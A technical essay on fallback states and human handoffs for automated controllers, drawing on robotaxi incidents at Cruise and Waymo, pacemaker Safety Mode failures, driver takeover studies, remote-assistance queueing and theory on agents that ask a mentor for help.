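The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a definition this flexible doesn't commit a manufacturer to anything. Writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, he proposes splitting the minimal risk condition in two. The *attainable* condition is the best one the vehicle can reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the surroundings. The *expected* condition leaves out the limits of the driving system. It is the one a properly working system would reach with the same vehicle in the same place.

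Smith gives three examples for a level 4 car:

- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. No driving system could get the car to the shoulder, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition.
- A blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road. Stopping in the lane is again the best that anyone could do.
- A collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, and the system can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane is still the attainable condition, but the expected one is a stop on the shoulder. The driving system has failed.

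Under the definition's expected condition, the car should stop outside active traffic lanes unless the rest of the vehicle or the surroundings prevent it. A manufacturer therefore can't lower the standard by building a worse system. If a car loses its main power supply and has no adequate backup, the expected condition stays the same and the car fails to reach it.

Smith argues that the difference between levels 3 and 4 disappears unless the minimal risk condition has to meet a minimum standard. If it is whatever state a system can reach, then any system that reliably stops has reached it. A car that stops in its lane when the driver ignores a warning would qualify as level 4, although it has long been the standard example of level 3.

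Smith made the argument again in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, after a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco during which Waymo's robotaxis appeared to stop in intersections and active lanes. He also called the expected change in wording to "mitigated" unfortunate.

There are good reasons for some flexibility. Smith concedes that the driving system is hard to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either, especially in a vehicle designed from the start to be driverless. A fixed destination could also lead a damaged car to drive farther than it should.

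Smith's proposal largely avoids this second danger because the car should still do the safest thing it can. After the deer strike, it stops in its lane, and the stop counts as a failure when somebody later assesses the design. A floor is most useful as a standard for these assessments. It gives manufacturers a reason to install redundant sensors and backup power, and it would give regulators a way to define which stops need reporting. It shouldn't be an instruction that the car follows regardless of its condition.

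Regulation No. 185 might indirectly set a similar minimum requirement. UN News reports that automated driving must match or exceed the performance of a competent human driver. A competent driver whose car still works wouldn't normally park in a live lane, so an authority could reject a safety case that depends on doing so. It isn't yet clear whether authorities will apply the standard to where a vehicle stops.

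### Ranking the possible stops

Designers can rank the possible stops, which keeps flexibility without accepting them all as equally good. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions because a system can degrade in many ways. Smith had earlier suggested a ranking that runs from stopping in place, through narrow and wide shoulders, to a parking lot or the entrance of a hospital emergency department.

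The robotaxi company Cruise used a hierarchy of this kind on the road. An engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator lists five degraded states.

| State | What has gone wrong | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | A minor fault that needs service | Continue working for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
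| DS3 | A fault that puts safe driving at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving functions | Slow down gradually on the backup system and steer clear of places such as intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving functions | Stop quickly in the lane |

Each step down sensibly requires less of the car. But the list describes malfunctions, so a car may not be in any of the five states when it can't interpret its situation even though all its components work.

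A better stopping place usually requires more driving. Suppose m is the probability of a serious crash while the car moves to the shoulder, r₁ and r₂ are the probabilities per minute that another vehicle hits it in the lane and on the shoulder, and help takes T minutes to arrive. If all these crashes are equally bad and fairly unlikely, the car should move only when

m < (r₁ − r₂)T

In an invented example, the risk of a crash is 1 in 10,000 per minute in the lane and 1 in 100,000 per minute on the shoulder, and help is 30 minutes away. Pulling over is then safer if the risk of crashing on the way is below 0.27 percent. A car with working sensors might have a 0.01 percent risk and should pull over. A car that can't detect traffic on its right might have a 1 percent risk and should stay where it is. If help were five minutes away, the limit would fall to 0.045 percent.

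### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent used the robotaxi's data to reconstruct what happened next, and Cruise published the analysis.

The pedestrian landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). The car would have had to start braking the moment she landed to avoid her, but it started about half a second later. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

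The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, and the fallback would have worked if the car had stayed there. But the software selected its response partly by where the car had been hit, which it determined from its tracking data just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying mostly out of view of the lidar (laser distance) sensors, which could detect only a raised leg pointing toward the next lane. The software therefore classified the collision as a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one, and chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

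The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the position. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again to find a better place, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

A wide-angle camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never classified or tracked them. The maneuver ended because of a much cruder signal, a mismatch between how far the left rear wheel and the other three had turned. At 5.8 seconds after the impact, this mismatch put the car into a degraded state that required an immediate stop, and the car came to rest three seconds later.

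Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, and the car was not in a degraded state beforehand. The car was in a situation its model didn't cover. Stopping in the outermost lane depended on the same tracking that had just lost a person and on a map that was wrong, while staying put required neither. The wheel comparison worked because it didn't require the car to identify what was wrong.

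The inequality gives the same answer. After a collision with something that could be a person, m has to include the chance that someone is under the car. Even a 5 percent chance is nearly 20 times the example's limit of 0.27 percent. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A rule that keeps the car still until a person has checked would sometimes block a lane because of a piece of debris, which is acceptable.

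Cruise then made its situation worse by not pointing out the second movement in its first meetings with regulators, where it played or tried to play a video of the crash. California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation on 24 October.

The crash also illustrates the gap in Regulation No. 185, because the car reached a stable stop but the harm occurred on the way. A manufacturer would presumably have to report an injury for other reasons. But if the same car had dragged a traffic cone for 20 feet and hurt no one, the regulation might not require a report, even though the incident would have been a valuable warning.

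Recordings could help investigators, but they may end too early. According to UNECE, amendments to the parallel global regulation require recording images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it. If the event were timed from the impact, such a recording would have included most of the dragging but ended 1.8 seconds before the robotaxi finally stopped.

### Pacemakers in Safety Mode

Boston Scientific's Accolade pacemakers have a fallback called Safety Mode for critical failures. If battery problems cause three resets within 48 hours, the pacemaker enters Safety Mode permanently, according to the FDA's *Pacemaker Recall*. The patient then needs an operation to replace the device.

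In Safety Mode the pacemaker provides only *unipolar* pacing and sensing, which means it uses its metal case as one of the two electrical contacts. Because the circuit runs through the chest, the device can pick up signals from nearby muscles as well as the heart. If it detects these muscle signals as heartbeats, it may withhold pulses that the patient needs. The FDA warns that interrupted pacing can cause a slow heartbeat, fainting and death.

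A manufacturing problem caused some Accolade pacemaker batteries to deliver too little power, according to FDA's *Accolade Pacemaker Devices by Boston Scientific* (2024). The pacemaker was most likely to reset when it needed extra power, for instance to transmit data. Most of the early cases happened while staff were reading data from the pacemaker at follow-up visits, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA and Boston Scientific issue urgent alert about pacemaker failures*, so a routine check could permanently end normal pacing.

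Safety Mode also uses more power than normal operation. This was a problem here because the battery itself had failed, though it might be acceptable after a failure elsewhere in the device. Estimates of remaining battery life become unreliable in this mode, so doctors can't use them to plan the replacement.

The danger depends heavily on the patient. The first two people who died were dependent on their pacemakers. In its December 2024 letter, Boston Scientific told doctors to replace a device in Safety Mode immediately if the patient was at high risk from interrupted pacing, and recommended non-urgent replacement for other patients. The FDA advised doctors to schedule timely surgery for anyone whose device had entered the mode.

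The first recall, in December 2024, covered about 13 percent of the Accolade pacemakers built before September 2018, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA's recall notice lists 832 injuries and two deaths. By 18 March 2026, Boston Scientific had reported 2,557 serious injuries and four deaths (FDA's *Pacemaker Correction*). These totals cover the whole battery problem, so some of the injuries may not have resulted from poor pacing in Safety Mode. The recalls now involve more than a million devices, according to Cardiovascular Business' *FDA details Class I recalls for more than 1 million pacemakers*.

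Boston Scientific has tried to keep pacemakers out of Safety Mode by changing their software. An update in August 2025 turned off a pacemaker's wireless data link once the battery's internal resistance rose too far. But the update didn't disable the link in every situation, and a nearby magnet could make a device misread its battery test and turn the link off needlessly. A second update, in March 2026, corrected both faults.

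A clinic can still trigger Safety Mode by reading a pacemaker with a handheld wand. According to the FDA, this risk applies to pacemaker-dependent patients who have certain models, no remote monitoring, and three years or less of battery life left. The battery warning may also be too sensitive, which could lead surgeons to remove pacemakers too early.

Turning off the link also stops remote monitoring, so the clinic can detect Safety Mode only at an office visit. The clinic's system does not list the patient as "not monitored" until after 14 days.

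### What makes a state safe

In both cases, the fallback depended on something that had already failed. The robotaxi needed accurate tracking to find a better place to stop, and the pacemaker needed a good battery. Designers can look for this problem by listing what each trigger for the fallback would disable and checking that the fallback works without those things. They should include sensing on that list, since a minimal-risk state is of little use if the equipment needs a clear view to reach it.

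In the fictional cooling hall, running all four chillers at full cooling is a fairly good fallback because it requires electricity and a working connection but no prediction of the load. It would fail in a power cut, so the hall needs a separate plan for that.

The equipment must also be able to stay in the minimal-risk state until help arrives. A car on a wide shoulder can often wait for hours, but a dependent patient in Safety Mode may not be able to wait for a convenient surgery date. In the hall, four chillers can remove 12 megawatts of heat, so they can handle an 8-megawatt load for as long as they keep running. At a load of 14 megawatts, the excess heat would bring the hall to its temperature limit in six minutes. The state is then safe only if the hall can shut down at least 2 megawatts of computing within that time.

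The most difficult requirement is that the state should be safe even without a correct diagnosis. A controller falls back because it can no longer reliably tell what situation it is in, so a state that is safe in only some situations may be the wrong one. Stopping insulin protects a person with low glucose but harms one with high glucose. Full cooling is right for an overloaded server hall, but if an unusually light load triggered the monitor, very cold water could cause condensation near the servers.

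If no single state is safe in every situation, the controller can choose between two using a simple measurement that doesn't depend on the decision model. The cooling hall's controller could start all four chillers if the air is above 24 °C and otherwise keep the present number running. Cruise's software also chose between two responses, an emergency stop and an outermost lane stop, but its choice depended on a detailed reconstruction of the collision. When the evidence is poor, the controller should default to the response that does less damage if the diagnosis is wrong.

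### Equipment that cannot stop

Some equipment has no minimal-risk state within reach. An aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. The nearest equivalent is being parked on the ground, and to get there the aircraft has to descend, approach and land, which are among the most demanding parts of the flight. A pacemaker can't stop either if the patient depends on it, and Safety Mode is meant to keep it pacing in a simpler way.

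Engineers call equipment *fail-operational* if it can keep performing its essential function after a failure. For an AI controller, this requires a backup that can do the essential part of the job in conditions the decision model doesn't cover. The simple controller that kept Nesti and colleagues' pendulum upright is a small example. Duplicating the AI would protect against a broken computer but not against these conditions, because both copies would use the same model.

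An aircraft also loses options while its controller decides what to do. Suppose a light aircraft loses its engine 1,500 m above flat ground. If it glides 9 m forward for every meter of height it loses, it can reach any field within 13.5 km in still air. At 33 m/s, the glide lasts almost seven minutes. If the controller spends two minutes flying directly away from the only suitable field, the aircraft ends up 4 km farther from it, with enough height left to glide about 9.5 km. It can then reach the field only if the field was within about 5.5 km at the start. A pilot who takes over at that point has less height to work with than when the engine failed.

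## Handing over to a person

A person can sometimes solve a problem that no stored setting fits, but only if the equipment stays safe until that person is ready.

### From the alarm to the first command

A handoff has five steps. Suppose the load in the fictional cooling hall jumps to 8 megawatts at 3 a.m., while the operator on duty is at the other end of the building. The times in the table are invented.

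| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The monitor raises an alarm and the operator's phone rings | 10 s |
| Attention | The operator stops other work and walks to the control desk | 60 s |
| Understanding | The operator checks loads and temperatures and looks for a fault | 90 s |
| Decision | The operator chooses between starting chillers and calling the tenant | 30 s |
| Control | The operator logs in and starts a third chiller | 20 s |

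The operator's first command comes after three and a half minutes, and the chiller needs another four to start. With two chillers running, the hall passes its 27 °C limit after six minutes, so the handoff fails even though the operator made no mistake.

If the controller starts the two idle chillers as soon as the monitor triggers, the air peaks at about 26 °C and then cools, so the operator can take an hour to decide. The controller's safe behavior has to last until the operator's command takes effect, because any of the five steps can take longer than planned and some alarms go unanswered. For the same reason, the FDA advises makers of automatic medical devices to allow for users' reaction time.

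Understanding the problem is likely to be the operator's slowest step when the decision model no longer applies. After a breakdown, a fault code points the operator to a component. But in the hall every component works, so an alarm that reads only "AI control off" leaves the operator searching for a fault that doesn't exist. A more useful alarm would give the present load, the range the model covers, what the fallback is doing and how long it can continue.

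### How long drivers take

Most measurements of handoffs come from level 3 cars, which have a driver on standby. According to Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback*, such a car may be able to stop safely by itself where there is a free shoulder, but it can't guarantee this everywhere. Where it can't stop safely, the driver is the fallback.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It measures takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 percent. A 2019 meta-analysis it cites, by Zhang and others, found an average of 2.72 s, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s. At 120 km/h, a car travels 91 m in 2.72 s and 660 m in 19.79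 s.

The table gives some of the results that Liang and colleagues collected from experiments by Körber, Li and Yoon with their respective colleagues.

| Driver and situation | Mean takeover time (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| Young, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) |
| Young, no other task, dense traffic | 3.52 s (1.17) |
| Young, on the phone, dense traffic | 3.66 s (1.24) |
| Young, reading, light traffic | 3.61 s (1.79) |
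| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 s (1.84) |
| Watching a video, visual alert | 2.42 s (1.09) |
| Watching a video, visual alert and vibration | 1.88 s (0.80) |

Dense traffic added almost a second to the takeover time, probably because the driver had more to take in, while a phone conversation made little difference. Adding vibration to a visual alert saved about half a second. But most of these results come from urgent situations, in which people react quickly. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier experiment without urgency, in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take over. The distribution has a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed around the average would leave many drivers too little time.

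Drivers also need time after they first turn the wheel before they can control the car safely. Liang and colleagues compared takeover times with the *time budgets* that researchers recommended, meaning the time from the request until the automation reaches its limit. Takeovers took 2.65 s on average, and the recommended budgets were 6 s longer. A car at 120 km/h travels about 290 m in a budget of that length. Many experiments use a budget of 7 s, although one of the studies behind that number found that drivers still understood the situation poorly.

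More time helps only up to a point. In a study by Wu and colleagues, drivers took over after 2.07 s on average when given 3 s, and after 3.47 s when given 11 s. If the request comes much too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

The time budgets in these experiments assume that the car can detect its limit in advance, as it can with the end of a mapped highway. A car that meets something its model doesn't cover may not detect it until it gets there, when no time is left. The car then has to make time by slowing down or stopping while the driver works out what is happening.

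Even drivers who are already watching the road need a moment when they take over. Wang and Zhou recorded 364 drivers using level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The drivers took over on their own initiative, and in 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the *time to collision* (the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 s after the switch-off.

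Wang and Zhou could not observe what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on, so the takeovers may not have caused the danger. Still, the finding suggests that a monitor should keep working for some seconds after a person takes control, and brake if the gap keeps shrinking.

### Advice from a distance

A robotaxi has no driver to alert, so it contacts a person elsewhere. The California DMV regulation *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two roles for that person. A *remote driver* steers and brakes in real time. A *remote assistant* gives the car information, advice or a new goal, and the car does the driving.

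Most companies use only assistants. Waymo had about 70 on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants don't watch particular cars. A car in an ambiguous situation sends a question to a pool of assistants and keeps making its own decisions while it waits. Waymo wrote in a letter to US senator Edward Markey that month that the average answer takes "a matter of seconds" and that the car resolves the great majority of questions before an answer arrives. Tesla also lets its staff drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph (16 km/h).

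The companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars can reject dangerous advice. But *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on their replies, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. This weakness is hard to remove, because the car checks the advice with the same model whose uncertainty led it to request help. The check will catch a suggestion to drive into a visible cyclist, but it may not catch a wrong answer to the question the car couldn't settle itself.

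Assistants can also fail to answer. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that gets no response would make a safe maneuver on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. The robotaxis in San Francisco needed a similar fallback in December 2025.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars.

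Waymo had prepared its cars to treat an intersection with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car could also ask a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

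Videos showed Waymo cars stopped at blocked intersections with their hazard lights on. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles, and he called Waymo's chief executive to have them removed. Waymo suspended service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to their depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

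Several outside experts suspected that the cars could also have lost contact with the assistants, because the blackout disrupted cellular networks. Waymo's account doesn't mention this. Both explanations could be true, since a poor connection also delays answers, but the two problems need different fixes. Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but a car that is still connected and waiting in a long queue might not trigger that fallback.

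In either case, the request for help made things worse. The cars already had a workable rule for dark signals, and the confirmation was an extra check. While waiting for an answer, a car often did nothing in one of the worst places to do so.

Waymo announced a software update that would give cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It would also revise its emergency procedures with the city and update the training it offers to police and fire crews. The software update is a sensible fix for power cuts, but it covers only a condition that Waymo now knows about. An earthquake or a flood could make every car request help at once with a problem the update doesn't cover. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, suggested mock disaster drills with city officials. Such a drill could deliberately overload the assistants to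 show what the cars do when nobody answers.

### When questions arrive faster than answers

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly a backlog can grow. Suppose ten assistants need one minute for each request. Together they clear 600 an hour. If 900 arrive in an hour, then after that hour

900 − 600 = 300 requests are waiting

and a new request waits

300/600 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes

The queue also lasts longer than the surge. If requests then fall to 500 an hour, the queue shrinks by only 100 an hour and takes three hours to clear.

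Delays begin before the assistants reach their limit, because requests don't arrive evenly. With 540 requests an hour, the ten assistants are busy 90 percent of the time. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary around one minute (exponentially, as the standard formula assumes), the average wait is about 40 seconds. That ordinary average is a poor guide to the wait in an emergency. If all 1,000 Waymo cars in San Francisco sent a request in the same minute, 70 assistants with nothing else to do would need over 14 minutes to answer them at one minute each.

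Hiring enough people for the worst hour is expensive, since most of them would be idle the rest of the year. There are cheaper remedies:

- An assistant can answer many cars together. One instruction to treat every dark signal in a district as a four-way stop could clear hundreds of requests, although a mistake would then affect hundreds of cars.
- The system can put urgent requests first, such as those from cars that are blocking an intersection.
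- The operator can reduce the number of vehicles in service. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its assistants are and does this when necessary.
- Each car can have a deadline. If no answer comes within, say, 20 seconds, it stops waiting and either follows its existing rule or pulls over.

The deadline is the most important of these because it still works when the others fail. It helps if the car sends its question early, while it can still wait at the curb.

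### New rules and later incidents

California has since adopted rules that set time limits for companies, mainly in their dealings with emergency services. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also order driverless cars out of an emergency area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet out of the area or around it, according to The Robot Report. Having assistants redirect cars one at a time would be too slow. At a minute per car, ten assistants would move only 20 cars in that time, so the order has to go to the whole fleet automatically.

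California requires a company's safety case to explain what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long responses take, and the average and maximum transmission delay. The safety case must also describe how the company tested that its operations can cope with those delays. Transmission is only a small part of the wait. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds to its American centers and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines, so even the slower connection adds far less time than a short queue.

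No federal standard covers these delays. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set one, along with qualifications for assistants and reporting requirements. All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help. Without those figures, nobody outside the companies can repeat the queue calculation for a real fleet.

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars again became stuck, this time in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio after a fireworks show. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Waymo attributed the disruption to congestion, and it isn't clear whether remote assistance played any part. The incident still matters for handoffs because a car uses up its battery while it waits for help. By August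 the company was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations "they have no script to handle" (The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026)).

### Alarms on a limited budget

A controller could also learn when a person's attention is worth asking for. In 2021, the organizers of the power-grid competitions tested a version in which agents could warn a human operator that they expected to fail (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

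Each alarm used one unit of an *attention budget*, which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. An agent could raise three alarms in a row but then had to wait about 16 hours for the next. An alarm counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before a blackout, and 35 minutes was ideal. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one was too vague to be useful. The agent also had to identify which of three areas was in trouble.

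An agent that avoided a blackout received 100 points for its alarms. One that failed after a valid alarm received up to 100, depending on the timing and the area. One that failed without a valid alarm lost 200. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70 percent.

The winning agent kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios and gave a valid alarm in five of the eight it lost. The runner-up gave valid alarms in four out of eight. The winner first searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overloaded line and raised an alarm only if it found none, which saved its limited alarms for serious trouble. Most of the failed alarms came too late, often just after the simulation had disconnected an important high-voltage line. The agents were also poor at naming the right area.

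Marot and colleagues then tried a simple alarm rule on two other controllers, one that did nothing and one that used simulation to choose corrective actions. The rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. Both controllers eventually failed in all 24 test scenarios. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of them for the do-nothing controller, but in only 10 for the capable, simulation-based one. Adding a simulation of further line failures to the rule raised these numbers to 21 and 13.

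Improving a controller can make its failures harder to predict. A more capable controller solves many of the problems that trigger the handover alarm, so those alarms are unnecessary, and its remaining failures have more complicated causes. A team that upgrades its AI should therefore retest the alarm.

No human operators took part in the competition, and an alarm had no effect on the grid. The results therefore show how well an agent can predict its own failure, but not whether a person could have prevented the blackout in 35 minutes.

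### Learning when to ask

Theorists have asked whether an agent can learn to act safely by itself if it may consult a *mentor*. In the model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent faces a new situation in every round and either acts or asks. If it asks, the mentor demonstrates what to do. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, the probability of getting through that round without an irreparable disaster. The chance of getting through all T rounds is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's *regret* is

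R = ∏ μ(mentor's actions) − ∏ μ(agent's actions)

The goal is for the regret to shrink towards zero as T grows, while the agent asks in an ever smaller share of rounds.

The agent can't learn by trial and error here, since one trial might be fatal. It instead assumes *local generalization*, meaning that if the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, with an added risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

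This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks for help less and less often can face a problem in which disaster is almost certain, even if the mentor would always avoid it. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the agent can't learn anything about one region from an answer in another. The agent never asks in most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess adds a little risk, and the risks accumulate. For example, 5,000 guesses that each carry a 0.1 percent risk leave a survival chance of 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent.

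The agent can do better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern simple enough for ordinary learning methods to learn. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero.

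The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. With n features describing each situation, the upper limit on the number of questions in T rounds grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit for a million rounds is 100,000 questions with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. A real agent might need far fewer, but a cooling plant or a street has many more than ten relevant features. The algorithm also needs a good measure of distance. Providing one is the task of the out-of-distribution detectors that did little better than chance at identifying a robot's failures.

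*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do a job well, in an environment where one action can permanently close off later options. The agent again comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. It never gets to start over, which is realistic for a plant or a vehicle.

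In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), the agent hands a decision to a mentor when its own estimate of future reward falls below a threshold. It also hands over at random times, which become rarer. The estimate comes from the agent's own models, so an agent that is confident but wrong might not hand over in time. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain. Its proofs assume that abstaining is always safe, although many null actions are unsafe. Even with that assumption, the agent cannot learn safely if every situation is far from anything it knows.

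*YRC-Bench* (2025) tests the same decision experimentally. An agent first masters a set of tasks alone and then works in changed conditions, where at each step it can act or let an expert take over. Its situation resembles that of a controller leaving its validity envelope, because the agent has had no practice at asking for help before the conditions change. The benchmark compares 23 methods in 19 environments.

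The proofs by Plaut and colleagues assume a mentor who answers every question immediately, and they limit how many questions one agent asks over a long period. Neither the assumption nor the limit helps much when many agents share a few mentors. If 1,000 cars each ask one question a day at random times, ten assistants receive about 42 an hour and are almost idle. If a blackout makes all the cars ask within the same hour, 400 of them are still waiting at the end of it. An agent in a fleet should therefore consider the length of the queue before it asks, much as the grid agents had to watch their attention budget.

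## Choosing a fallback and putting several in order

No fallback target is safest for every machine. Stopping at once suits a robot arm above an empty table, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that stopping may cause harm when a robot is keeping its balance, holding someone up or carrying something dangerous. Designers therefore have to choose a target for each system in advance, because once the monitor triggers, there are only minutes to act in the cooling hall and seconds in a car.

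### Four questions

Four questions narrow the choice:

1. Does the system stay safe if left alone? The answer may differ between an output that drops to zero and one that stays at its last value.
2. Do the assumptions behind the approved configuration still hold?
3. Can the system reach a minimal-risk state and stay in it?
4. Can a competent person act in time?

The answers are most useful as lengths of time. In the fictional cooling hall at 8 megawatts, two chillers keep the air within its limit for six minutes, so doing nothing fails after that. Waiting for the operator also fails, because the operator needs seven and a half minutes, including the time a chiller takes to start. The remaining options are the February settings, which work as long as the load stays below 9 megawatts, and running four chillers, which works as long as they have power.

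An insulin pump can safely pause for an hour or two but not for a whole night, so a yes or no answer about whether pausing is safe would be misleading. Pump users usually take no long-acting insulin (*Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*), so they have no reserve when the pump stops. Ketones, acids that can become dangerous, may develop within four to six hours (*Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*). A Medtronic algorithm that FDA (2026) cleared in January, for example, suspends insulin for at least 30 minutes when glucose is low or falling, and resumes after two hours at the latest.

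If all four answers are no, the system shouldn't run on its decision model in those conditions. Kröger and Brettin (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Automated vehicles*, that if a private car could not make an acceptable stop on some road, its operational design domain should probably exclude that road, even if the car can drive there.

### Comparing the costs

When several targets remain, designers can estimate the cost of each one:

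C = p·h + (1 − p)·r·T

Here p is the probability that the target fails and h is the harm if it does. A target that works still causes some harm r per minute, such as wasted electricity or lost production, for the T minutes until a person takes over.

In an illustrative example, a failure causes 100 units of harm. An approved setting has p = 0.02 and r = 0.01. A shutdown is less likely to fail, with p = 0.001, but costs more while it lasts, with r = 0.1. The two costs are

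approved setting: 2 + 0.0098T

shutdown: 0.1 + 0.0999T

The shutdown and the approved setting cost the same if a person arrives after T = 1.9/0.0901, or about 21 minutes. If the person arrives after 10 minutes, the shutdown costs 1.1 and the approved setting 2.1. If the person arrives after an hour, the shutdown costs 6.1 and the approved setting 2.6.

The designers should choose one target at the start, based on how long they expect the wait to be, rather than switch targets after 21 minutes. A system that shuts down, waits 21 minutes and then changes to the approved setting incurs the loss from the shutdown and still takes on the 2 percent risk, which adds up to about 4.6 over an hour.

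Nuclear engineers made this kind of comparison in the 1990s. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a safe shutdown depends on working cooling systems. But US rules typically required a plant to shut down when these systems failed and the staff could not repair them in time. In *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown* (1993), Mankamo, Kim and Samanta calculated whether it would be safer for a plant in Mississippi to keep running during the repair.

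Risk peaked at the start of a shutdown, while the plant changed state, and was usually lower afterwards. The plant had three sets of pumps and pipes for its standby service water. With one set out of order, shutting down was safer only if the repair took longer than about three days. With two out of order, shutting down was about twice as likely to damage the reactor core as keeping the plant running during an average repair, although the rules required an immediate shutdown. Mankamo and colleagues also advise against attempting a repair until the deadline and then shutting down, because the plant incurs both the risk of running with the fault and the risk of shutting down.

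US reactor operators may now use a related calculation, a real-time risk estimate, to extend some repair deadlines to as much as 30 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved 65 reactor-unit applications to do this by September 2025 (*Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*).

### What the formula leaves out

A reactor operator can estimate p from detailed risk models and equipment records, but nobody has records for conditions that are new to the decision model, so p is the least reliable number in the formula. Designers can instead calculate how large p may be before the choice changes. If the wait is an hour, the approved setting in the example remains a better choice than the shutdown until its probability of failure reaches about 5.5 percent. About 53 tests without a failure would show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below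 that level. Showing with the same confidence that the shutdown's probability of failure is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 such tests. The tests have to resemble the conditions in which the fallback will run, which is difficult when those conditions are unexpected.

The formula also treats harm as building up at a steady rate. Missing insulin does little harm in the first hour but a great deal after several hours, so an average wait can understate the danger. A user who responds to the alarm after one hour on nine nights and after ten hours on the tenth has an average wait of less than two hours.

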